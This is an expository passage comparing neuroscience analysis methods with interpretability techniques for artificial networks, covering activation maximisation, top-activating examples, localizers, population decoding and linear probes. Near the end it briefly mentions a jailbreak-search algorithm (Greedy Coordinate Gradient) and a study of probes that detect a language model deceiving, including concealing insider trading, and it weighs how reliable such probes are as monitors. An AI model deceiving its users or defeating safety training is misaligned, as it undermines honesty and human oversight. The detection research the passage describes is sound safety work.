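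In *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, Zipser (1989) reports that the network's hidden units closely resembled area 7a neurons. The total response of every hidden unit, and of 80 per cent of the neurons, varied linearly with horizontal and vertical eye position. For the part of the response evoked by the visual stimulus, the resemblance depended on how the network had to encode its output. This part varied steadily with eye position in 78 per cent of hidden units under one output code and 36 per cent under another, compared with 55 per cent of neurons. Zipser later wrote that the hidden units could account in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

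The resemblance doesn't show that the brain learns by back-propagation. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan got similar units from a form of reinforcement learning. Some of the resemblance didn't depend on training, since three of the most complex receptive fields in Zipser's comparison belonged to units that still had their random starting connections.

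Another of Zipser's networks had only two hidden units and learned to copy a blurred spot from its input to its output. Each unit's activation changed across the image along one axis, and the two axes were at right angles, so together the units gave the spot's coordinates. When Zipser retrained the network from different random starting weights, the pair still encoded the spot's location, but both axes had rotated by an arbitrary angle. The units also had strong orientation tuning when Zipser tested them with a dark bar, although the network had been trained only on round spots. A physiologist who had measured only their orientation tuning might have called them orientation detectors.

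Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, focused on this kind of mistake. They trained a network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, describe the design. The network had 122 input units with round receptive fields like those of retinal cells, 27 hidden units, and 24 output units whose broadly tuned responses encoded the size and direction of the curvature. After about 40,000 presentations of 2,000 images, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

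Most of the hidden units had developed elongated receptive fields, with excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, like those of simple cells in V1. They developed these fields even though the training images contained no sharp edges and the task did not require detecting any. Physiologists commonly took V1 cells with such fields to be edge or bar detectors.

The hidden units' outgoing connections gave a better idea of what they did. Some units' connections distinguished between directions of curvature, and others' distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units with round receptive fields separated the larger curvature from the smaller. Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's outgoing connections its "projective field", by analogy with the receptive field. A stimulus search shows what drives a unit, but the unit's function also depends on what the next layer does with its activation.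 Researchers can read the outgoing weights directly in an artificial network, whereas tracing a neuron's outgoing connections in a brain takes a research project of its own.

Even the two fields together may not be enough. Sejnowski and Lehky noted that some hidden units had irregular receptive fields, and that combinations of units might provide information that examining each unit alone would miss.

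### Reverse correlation with negative activations

The formula for the spike-triggered average divides by the total number of spikes. A neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, but many hidden units have negative activations, which can cancel the positive ones and make the total zero. An example is a linear unit with activation 2x₁ + x₂, tested on the same four two-pixel stimuli as before.

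| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Activation | Activation × stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | (3, 3) |
| | Sum | 0 | (8, 4) |

We can't divide (8, 4) by the total activation, because the total is zero. Dividing it by the number of stimuli, 4, gives (2, 1), which is exactly the unit's weights. Dividing by the total is also unreliable when the total is close to zero. If the unit adds a constant of 0.1, the total is 0.4 and the result is (20, 10). If the constant is −0.1, the result is (−20, −10), which points in the opposite direction to the weights. Dividing by the number of stimuli gives (2, 1) in both cases, because the stimuli sum to zero and the constant cancels out.

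For stimuli with a mean of zero, the corrected average is

a = (1/N) Σ hₜsₜ

where hₜ is the activation for stimulus sₜ and N is the number of stimuli. If the unit is linear, a equals the stimuli's covariance matrix C multiplied by the weights w, so C⁻¹a recovers the weights. This is the same calculation as fitting a linear regression. If the unit applies a nonlinear function σ and the stimuli are Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, a equals w multiplied by the average slope of σ over the stimuli. A ReLU with no constant has a slope of 1 for half of the noise images and 0 for the other half, so the average is half the weights. For a unit that responds equally to a stimulus and its negative, the slopes cancel and the average is zero. It is also zero for a ReLU unit that the noise never switches on.

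In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) fed a million random patterns to small image-recognition networks. The averages for some units in one network were blank, so they replaced that network's ReLUs with tanh, a smooth function whose outputs range from −1 to 1. They report that the averages then matched the filters the network had learned from real images. Theory predicts this match for the first layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of pixels. Units in deeper layers have no single filter to recover, so an average is at best a rough summary.

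Borji and Lin also applied the idea to whole networks. They took a network that could read handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy, had it classify a million noise images, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like the digits, although the network classified most of the noise as 8. Borji and Lin then used the averages as templates and matched each real digit to the template it overlapped most. This classified 25.8 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance and 63.1 per cent for templates made by averaging the training images. Templates from a simpler classifier, logistic regression, didn't look like digits, yet they classified 47.6 per cent correctly. How recognizable an average looks is therefore a poor guide to how much information it holds.

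The approach worked less well on harder images. The noise templates correctly classified 23.7 per cent of small colour photographs in ten categories. For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, Borji and Lin used noise with some of the structure of photographs. The best network's templates classified 0.18 per cent correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance, and that network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the categories. Noise rarely contains anything close enough to the effective stimuli, which is also a problem in studying the higher visual areas of the brain.

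Noise did reveal one bias that ordinary testing would have missed. Borji and Lin added a small cross to the corner of half the zeros in a set of digits, relabelled those zeros as ones, and trained a network on the result. The network performed almost perfectly on normal digits, but its noise averages had a strong spot in that corner.

### Top examples and synthesised images

The usual alternative to noise is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate a unit most, called its top-activating examples. *DUNE* (2026) describes this procedure for image networks, where each example is a region of an image, because different regions may contain different things. In a language model, an example is a token (a word or part of a word) together with the text before it. One pass through the dataset gives examples for every unit. However, the method can't find anything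 that the dataset lacks or separate features that always occur together. If every photograph of a sheep in the dataset also shows grass, the top examples won't show whether a unit responds to sheep or to grass.

Activation maximisation creates an input instead. Starting from a random image x, a computer repeatedly applies the update

x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

The derivative measures how a small change to each pixel affects the unit's activation h, and η sets the step size. For an active ReLU unit in the first layer, the derivative is the unit's weights, so the image comes to resemble them. In deeper layers, the derivative changes with the image, and the search usually ends at a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains. Neuroscientists use the same method to make most exciting inputs from digital twins. An image made for a hidden unit doesn't need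 to be checked on a real cell afterwards, because the network itself is being studied.

Without further constraints, the search tends to produce images full of fine, repetitive patterns that mean little to people. Researchers often shift or distort the image slightly at random after each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead steers the search towards images whose features inside the network have the same statistics as those of real photographs. The resulting images are easier to understand, but part of what people recognize in them comes from the constraint rather than from the unit.

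To search for a group's preferred input, a researcher replaces the activation of one unit with a weighted sum:

maximise v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x)

With equal weights, the search finds an input that drives a set of units together, such as a channel, which consists of the copies of one filter at different places in the image. With other weights, it can find the input for any direction. For neuron A and its neighbour in the two-pixel world, weights of 1 and −1 would lead the search to (1, −1), the stimulus that separates them.

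A large sum can also come from a few very active units. With equal weights, activations of 10 and 0 give a larger sum than activations of 4 and 4, although the second pair fits the idea of a joint response better. To avoid this, *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides the sum by the length of the activation vector, so that the score depends on the pattern of activation and not its overall strength. By this measure, (4, 4) scores higher than (10, 0) because it matches the equal weights perfectly. The paper used directions fitted to concepts such as "boat" and "pool table", and the synthesised images showed exaggerated features of those concepts.

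### Searching for text

A language model first converts each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A researcher can calculate how to change an embedding to raise a unit's activation, but the changed vector usually matches no token in the vocabulary. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls such vectors "soft tokens". They give the search far more freedom, but nobody can read them as text. *ContextBench* (2025) describes earlier attempts to solve this problem as partly successful, and only on smaller models.

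Greedy Coordinate Gradient, first developed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training, searches only over real tokens. It uses the derivative to estimate how the activation would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the one at a given position. It then tries a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that these estimates were poor. High-ranked replacements raised the activation hardly more often than low-ranked ones, although the biggest gains were mostly near the top of the ranking. The results also depended on chance. When they ran the search several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20 per cent of the highest activation in a large dataset.

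Cardoso and colleagues' own method starts from several groups of prompts, built from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps the groups separate so that one prompt that scores well by chance doesn't dominate the search. They tested it on 486 directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from a network's activations. Their method reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 70.4 per cent of the directions.

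These searches often find gibberish prompts, so researchers have often added a penalty for unnatural text. Cardoso and colleagues found that this penalty lowered the activations of Greedy Coordinate Gradient's prompts without making them easier to interpret. Three raters compared prompts for 60 directions with the dataset examples that activated each direction most. For prompts found without the penalty, the ratings correlated with activation at 0.645, and the great majority of prompts that produced higher activations than the best dataset example were interpretable. A meaningless prompt may therefore often be the result of a search that got stuck. However, the raters judged how well prompts agreed with the top examples, so a prompt could get a high rating despite errors in the examples themselves.

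Cardoso and colleagues also searched for text that activates two directions at once. They scored each prompt with (h₁^0.1 + h₂^0.1)^10, which strongly rewards balance between the two activations, h₁ and h₂. Activations of 10 and 0 score 10, while activations of 4 and 4 score 4,096. For one direction that responded to Marvel films and another that responded to magnets, the search produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark. The search failed for some other pairs, such as two directions that each require a particular word at the same position.

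### How top examples mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated unit 221 asked what songs meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out or handing over objects. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the unit encodes.

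Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single units, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, although there was no prior reason to think these directions were meaningful.

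Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. Different datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each are about different things. This is a serious problem for searches on groups of units, because a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that the network uses the direction. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. They also found that some words became steadily more or less common along a unit's whole range, so not all the patterns were illusory.

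*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect all units. It studied units that promote one particular next word, which are likely to behave consistently. Its top examples for each unit also came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It concedes that a unit could still mislead if its highest activations all occur in one kind of text.

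Even with a varied dataset, a unit's top activations show only part of its behaviour. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts produced partly separate ranges of activation in some language model units and completely overlapping ranges in others. Where the ranges are partly separate, top examples would show only the concept with the highest range. *DUNE* relies on several of a mixed unit's concepts appearing among its top examples so that it can separate them, and notes that including more examples may capture a wider variety of concepts. Adding examples should help when the concepts produce similar activations, but less when one of them produces only mid-range activations.

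A description can also fit all the top examples and still be too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animals" fits every top example, but showing the unit some cats would expose the mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two simple checks to the measures behind 19 evaluation methods. Most of the commonly used measures failed at least one check, including those that judged a description only on highly activating inputs.

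Lehky and Sejnowski's point about outgoing connections applies to language models too. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on activating inputs often failed to capture a feature's effect on what the model writes. Descriptions based on the words the feature makes more likely did this better, and combining the two worked best overall.

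### What a synthesised image leaves out

A synthesised image does cause the activation, so it avoids some of the accidental associations in a dataset. But it may do so through a path in the network that natural images never use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen. They built networks that make activation maximisation produce misleading images, by adding a small circuit that checks whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image. Given photographs, a unit responded to feathers as usual, but activation maximisation on the same unit produced a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an image-recognition network, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

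They then looked for a similar problem in an unaltered Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each output unit, because the correct category of these units is known, and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 matches two photographs of the same category and 0 matches photographs of different categories. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0. In these layers, the activations for an image synthesised for "cat" were no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

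Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is largest and smallest reveals very little about the rest of it. For example, two units might respond to brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Both have an activation of 0 in the dark and 1 at full brightness, but one switches on at a brightness of 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Their most and least exciting inputs are identical, yet at medium brightness one is fully active and the other is inactive. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5, which is wrong by half the range for both units. The proof covers neural networks in general, including trained ones. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight-line function of a single input.

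This result concerns the worst case, and real units may be better behaved. The comparison with photographs is more worrying because it concerns an ordinary network, though it tested only one network and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples alongside them.

### Brain-imaging tests on networks

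A functional localizer is a standard test for finding specialised regions in a person's brain. The person views faces, objects, scenes and other images in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The region that responds more to faces than to objects is that person's face area. Researchers can run the same images through a network and select the units that prefer one category. Unlike a search for the best input, a localizer compares average responses to whole categories and identifies a group of units.

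In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) ran a human localizer on 35 image networks. They found robust category-selective units in all the pretrained networks and in none of the untrained ones. They then compared these units with nine category-selective brain regions in eight people, using 515 new images. The table shows the median correlations.

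| Comparison | Average response of the region or units | Pattern across the region or units |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain with another's | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Network with brain | 0.56 | 0.21 |

No network matched the agreement between people in any region. The gap was proportionally larger for the patterns than for the averages, so the averages understate how much the units differ from the brain as an ensemble. The human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the place area responds less to scenes that contain people, but the networks' units reproduced neither effect. A group of units that prefers faces, as a brain region does, is therefore not necessarily a model of that region.

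Training affects how many units a localizer finds. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) reports category-selective tuning in networks trained on photographs without labels. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (Lu and Wang, 2025) compares a network trained only to classify images with a copy further trained to produce language embeddings for the same images. Lu and Wang checked the units' preferences on images they had not used to select the units. The table gives the share of selective units in one late layer.

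| Category | Images only | Images and language |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The network with language training had a larger number of selective units, but they were less selective on average. CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, showed the same pattern. Lu and Wang conclude that learning language spreads information about categories over more units.

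These percentages depend heavily on the definition of "selective". Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four common measures of face selectivity to one network. Up to 20 per cent of the units in a layer were face-selective by one measure, but never more than 3 per cent by the others. The choice of measure might also help explain why some earlier studies did find selective units in untrained networks. Lu and Wang used the same criterion for both networks, so their comparison is more reliable than the individual percentages.

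Some localizers always take the top 1 per cent of units instead of setting a threshold, so they select units even when none is strongly selective. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) selected units for objects in this way. These units responded significantly more to objects than to any other category, but their selectivity (d′, the difference between average responses relative to their spread) was only 0.14, whereas Lado and Dobs required 0.65 for faces.

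Researchers use the same approach on language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1 per cent of units whose absolute activations differed most. A strongly negative activation therefore counts as a strong response, whereas firing rates cannot be negative. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises an earlier study that used a localizer to identify a "language network" inside language models. It argues that the localizer may have picked out outlier units, in which case the harm from ablating them (switching them off) would not show that they specialise in language.

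A localizer can also miss information that a network has. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) built encoding models from artificial networks and fitted them to brain responses. The models accurately predicted how the face, place and body regions respond to images. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the units a localizer selects were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those regions' responses. Much of the useful information must therefore lie in the activity of units that show no clear preference for a category.

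## Decoding information from a whole group's activity

A decoder can combine the activity of all units, including those with no clear preference, which a localizer leaves out. Its estimate can therefore be accurate even if each neuron or unit is only loosely tuned.

### The population vector

In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner showed how well a simple decoder, the population vector, could predict the direction of a monkey's arm movements. The monkey held its hand on a central button and then reached for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. Of the 282 neurons they studied in motor cortex, 224 had tuning curves of the same broad shape:

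firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, b is a baseline rate, and k measures how strongly direction affects the rate. The rate is highest for movements in the preferred direction, lowest for those in the opposite direction, and changes gradually in between. The researchers found no neurons that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

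To calculate the population vector, we draw an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the size of the difference between the neuron's firing rate and its baseline, and the arrow points backwards if the rate is below baseline. The sum of the arrows gives the estimated direction. Suppose that the monkey moves its arm at 30 degrees, and that four neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each neuron fires at 10 + 8 cos θ spikes per second, where θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction.

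| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Arrow (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.93 | 6.93 | (6.93, 0) |
| 90° | 14.00 | 4.00 | (0, 4.00) |
| 180° | 3.07 | −6.93 | (6.93, 0) |
| 270° | 6.00 | −4.00 | (0, 4.00) |
| Sum | | | (13.86, 8.00) |

The point (13.86, 8.00) lies at an angle of 30 degrees, which is correct. No single neuron could have given this answer. The second neuron, for example, fires at 14 spikes per second for movements at both 30 and 150 degrees. The two neurons that fire below their baselines contribute as much as the other two.

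With the 224 real neurons, the population vector missed the direction of movement by 15.8 degrees on average. In a second monkey, with only 12 suitable neurons, the error was 30.4 degrees. Random groups of 12 neurons from the first monkey gave almost the same error, 29.7 degrees, so the small sample probably explains the difference. When the monkey had to wait up to three seconds before moving, the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement. *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) extended the analysis to 475 neurons.

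The population vector can point in the wrong direction if the preferred directions are unevenly distributed. If we add a fifth neuron that also prefers 0 degrees, the sum becomes (20.78, 8.00), and the estimate falls from 30 to 21 degrees even though the movement hasn't changed.

### Decoders fitted to data

A linear decoder can correct this because it learns its weights from examples:

estimate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + c

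The values r₁ to rₙ are the neurons' firing rates. The researcher chooses the weights and the constant c to make the estimates as close as possible to the true values in a set of recordings. Decoding a direction of movement takes two such sums, one for the x component and one for the y component. With the five neurons above, halving the weights of the two that prefer 0 degrees restores the estimate of 30 degrees. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether an image shows a face, the decoder compares the sum with a threshold.

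A Bayesian decoder starts from a model of how each neuron responds and applies Bayes' rule. If the neurons vary independently of one another for any given stimulus s, then

P(s | r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ P(s) × P(r₁ | s) × … × P(rₙ | s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A common model for spike counts is the Poisson distribution, in which a neuron that fires λ spikes on average fires exactly r spikes with probability λʳe^(−λ)/r!.

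A standard application is decoding an animal's position from its place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Suppose that in a short interval one place cell fires an average of 4 spikes when a rat is at the left end of a track and 1 when it is at the right end. Another cell averages 1 spike at the left end and 2 at the right. We then observe 2 spikes from the first cell and 1 from the second. This response has a probability of 0.054 at the left end and 0.050 at the right. If the rat spends equal time at both ends, it is slightly more likely to be at the left end, with a probability of 52 per cent. But if it spends three quarters of its time at the right end, the same response means it is more likely to be there, with a probability of 73 per cent.

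*Interpreting neuronal population activity by reconstruction* (Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues, 1998) brought decoding methods into a common framework and applied them to place cells. Linear decoders have worked well enough for place cells and motor cortex. Bayesian decoders may be more useful in visual areas, where responses are less linear.

A decoder needs to be tested on data that was not used to fit it. With 200 neurons and 100 trials, a linear decoder usually has enough adjustable weights to reproduce any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore set some trials aside, fit the decoder to the rest, and measure its accuracy on the trials they set aside. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different trials set aside until every trial has been used for testing.

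Decoding accuracy also needs to be compared with chance. In *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task*, decoders applied to neurons in the visual cortex identified which image was on the screen with 86.7 per cent accuracy and whether the image had just changed with 79.4 per cent accuracy. Chance was 12.5 per cent for the first question and 50 per cent for the second, so the first result was much further above chance. Accuracy stopped improving after about 100 neurons, so further neurons mostly repeated information the decoder already had.

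### Decoding patterns from brain scans

Decoding also works on measurements much coarser than spikes. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing very many neurons. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object, and scrambled images. They tested whether the pattern across many voxels could identify the category a person was viewing, even without the voxels that responded most to that category.

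For their simple decoder, they split each person's scans into odd-numbered and even-numbered runs and averaged the patterns for each category within each half. They then checked whether, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated more strongly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. The table shows how often this comparison gave the right answer, where guessing would be right half the time.

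| Voxels included | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| All voxels whose response depended on category | 96% |
| The same, without voxels that responded most to either of the two categories | 94% |
| Only voxels that responded most to houses | 93% |
| Only voxels that responded most to small man-made objects | 94% |
| Only voxels that responded most to cats | 85% |
| Only voxels that responded most to faces | 83% |

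Removing the voxels with the strongest responses made little difference to decoding, so weaker responses carried much of the information. Even the voxels that responded most strongly to faces distinguished between most of the other categories, though not reliably between shoes and the rest. The decoder also used patterns evoked by photographs to identify the category of line drawings, and the reverse, with 96 per cent accuracy, so it was not relying only on the brightness or texture of the photographs.

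Haxby and colleagues concluded that the representations of faces and objects are distributed and overlapping, and that the face area is part of a wider system that represents all objects. The first conclusion has better support than the second, because the information about houses in the face area may play no part in recognizing houses. The results also describe voxels rather than individual neurons, and a pattern spread over many voxels could still come from neurons that each respond to only one category.

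### Information without selective neurons

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues tested more directly whether a population can carry information that its individual neurons appear to lack. They analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in memory and planning. Two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then had to recognize the sequence, while in others they had to look at the two objects in the right order. The four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

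Decoders could identify the task, the first object and the second object from the population's activity, with accuracies that peaked close to 100 per cent. Rigotti and colleagues then removed every neuron's selectivity for one of these variables. To remove task selectivity, they added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They kept every neuron, although *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure as excluding the selective neurons. The decoder could still identify the task. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose towards the original level as the monkey saw more objects.

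An invented neuron shows how this is possible.

| | Object A | Object B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The neuron's average rate is the same in both tasks, so by the usual test it is not selective for the task. But a decoder that outputs "task 2" when the rate is below 7.5 and "task 1" otherwise is correct in three of the four conditions. Adding more neurons of this kind can't take a linear decoder beyond three out of four, because any weighted sum of their rates has the same average in both tasks. At least one condition must therefore fall on the wrong side of the threshold. With c equally common conditions, the maximum accuracy is 1 − 1/c. This is 50 per cent when only the task varies, 88 per cent for the eight conditions after the first object, and 96 per cent for all 24. The maximum rises during the trial, as the measured accuracy did.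 Getting close to it takes many neurons that mix the variables in different ways.

Nonlinear mixing also increases the number of distinctions that a linear decoder can learn. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups, and Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear decoder could learn. For simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, the estimate was below 2⁸, or 256. For the prefrontal neurons, it approached the maximum, although reaching it required adding artificial neurons with the same statistics as the recorded ones. The number fell on trials where the monkey made a mistake, which suggests that the diversity of responses matters for behaviour.

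According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, mixed selectivity also lets a population encode several variables with little interference when later neurons read out one of them. Trained networks develop mixed selectivity too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 22 per cent of the units in a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, responded to both the task rule and the sensory input.

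A researcher who tested each neuron in the altered data for task selectivity would have found none, and might have concluded that the area did not encode the task. Someone who tests an artificial network's hidden units one at a time could make the same mistake when the information is distributed across them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear decoder fitted to a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model encodes the tense of a sentence. They run several thousand labelled sentences through the model and save the layer's activation vector h at the last token of each. They then choose a weight for each unit, forming the vector w, and a constant b, so that

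P(past tense) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for sentences in the past tense and close to 0 for the others. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences. The weights w define a direction in the layer, and repeating the procedure for each layer shows where tense becomes easy to decode.

A linear decoder accepts any real numbers, including negative activations, so it can be fitted to artificial units and tested on held-out data the same way as for neurons. Bayesian decoders need more adjustment. The Poisson distribution describes counts, so it doesn't apply to activations. A hidden unit also usually gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so the probabilities have to describe variation between different inputs in the same category, such as different sentences in the past tense, instead of variation between repeated trials.

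High accuracy can still mislead, because a probe with enough training data may learn facts about the labels that have little to do with how the network organizes information. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for "cat", that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. If it does almost as well on the control task as on real parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar.

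Keeping the decoder simple is another safeguard. An ordinary layered image network computes every activation from the pixels, so no hidden layer contains more information about the image than the pixels do. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore recognize cats from the pixels alone, by doing the kind of processing that the network does. A linear probe can do little of this processing, so its success shows that the layer already holds the information in a form that is easy to decode. However, a linear probe will miss information that the layer holds in a nonlinear form.

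Tests under new conditions help rule out accidental associations. If all the past-tense sentences in the training set come from history books, a probe may learn to recognize history. Testing it on sentences from recipes would expose the problem. Haxby and colleagues used the same kind of test when they switched from photographs to line drawings. Georgopoulos and colleagues also found that the population vector still predicted the direction of movement when the monkey started from new positions.

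Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this kind of test in 2025, when they trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One training set contrasted the model's activations when it was told to be honest with its activations when it was told to deceive. They then tested the probes in different situations, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. Neuroscientists use the same measure to assess how well a single neuron's firing rate distinguishes two conditions, as Bayones and colleagues describe.

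With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. This is impressive for a weighted sum, but it would not be enough for a monitor if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. The result also doesn't establish what the direction represents. It might track an intention to deceive, or something that usually goes with deception, such as the subject of the conversation.

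### Decodable but unused

The main objection to decoding is that, even with good controls, it does not show that a system uses the decoded information. Suppose one hidden unit encodes an object's shape and another encodes its colour, but the colour unit has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can decode colour perfectly, yet changing the colour unit's activation would not affect the output.

Researchers can look for signs that the brain uses the information they decode by relating decoding to behaviour. *Decoding the Brain* describes an early study in which people in a scanner judged shapes. The researchers reasoned that if a region's information guides behaviour, it should be easier to decode when the person answers correctly. Their results were among the first indications that behaviour does not draw on all decodable information.

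Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, compared decoding results with reaction times. For each small neighbourhood of voxels, they fitted a linear decoder that separated, for example, animate from inanimate objects. If the brain makes its decision from the same information in a similar way, people should categorise images far from the decoder's boundary faster than images close to it. The reaction times came from a separate group of people who categorised the same images online. The table shows the number of voxels at which the category was decodable, and the number at which distance from the boundary predicted reaction times.

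| Categories | Decodable | Predicted times for first category | Predicted times for second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 | 0 |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 | 0 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 | 0 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 | 0 |

Information about category was therefore much more widespread than information that predicted behaviour. The brain might still use the information at the voxels where the result was zero, either by combining the voxels differently from the decoder or by using the information for something other than quick categorisation. The people in the scanner were also doing an unrelated task. A positive result doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either, and Grootswagers and colleagues say that it does not imply a causal link with behaviour.

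The evidence from language models is more direct, because researchers can choose what a network learns and can alter its activations. Hu and colleagues cite two papers from 2021. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information about particular properties from a language model's activations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on that property.

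Decoding does still show what information is available. Zhang and colleagues say its first purpose is to measure the information in a population, and its second is to offer insight into how the brain might use that information. A linear probe is also a good guide to what information is available in a standard layered artificial network, because each unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the same activations. If a probe can decode a property, a unit in the next layer could compute the same sum, though training may not have given any unit those weights. If linear probes fail despite plenty of data, a single unit in the next layer probably can't read out the property either, though several layers together might.

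For some purposes, it is enough that information is available in neurons' activity. Bayones and colleagues point to brain-computer interfaces that decode intended movements or speech from people's neurons. Such a device is useful as long as it decodes the right intention, even if the brain reads the same neurons in another way. But to explain how a brain or network produces its own behaviour, researchers need evidence that it uses the information, which they usually test by ablation.

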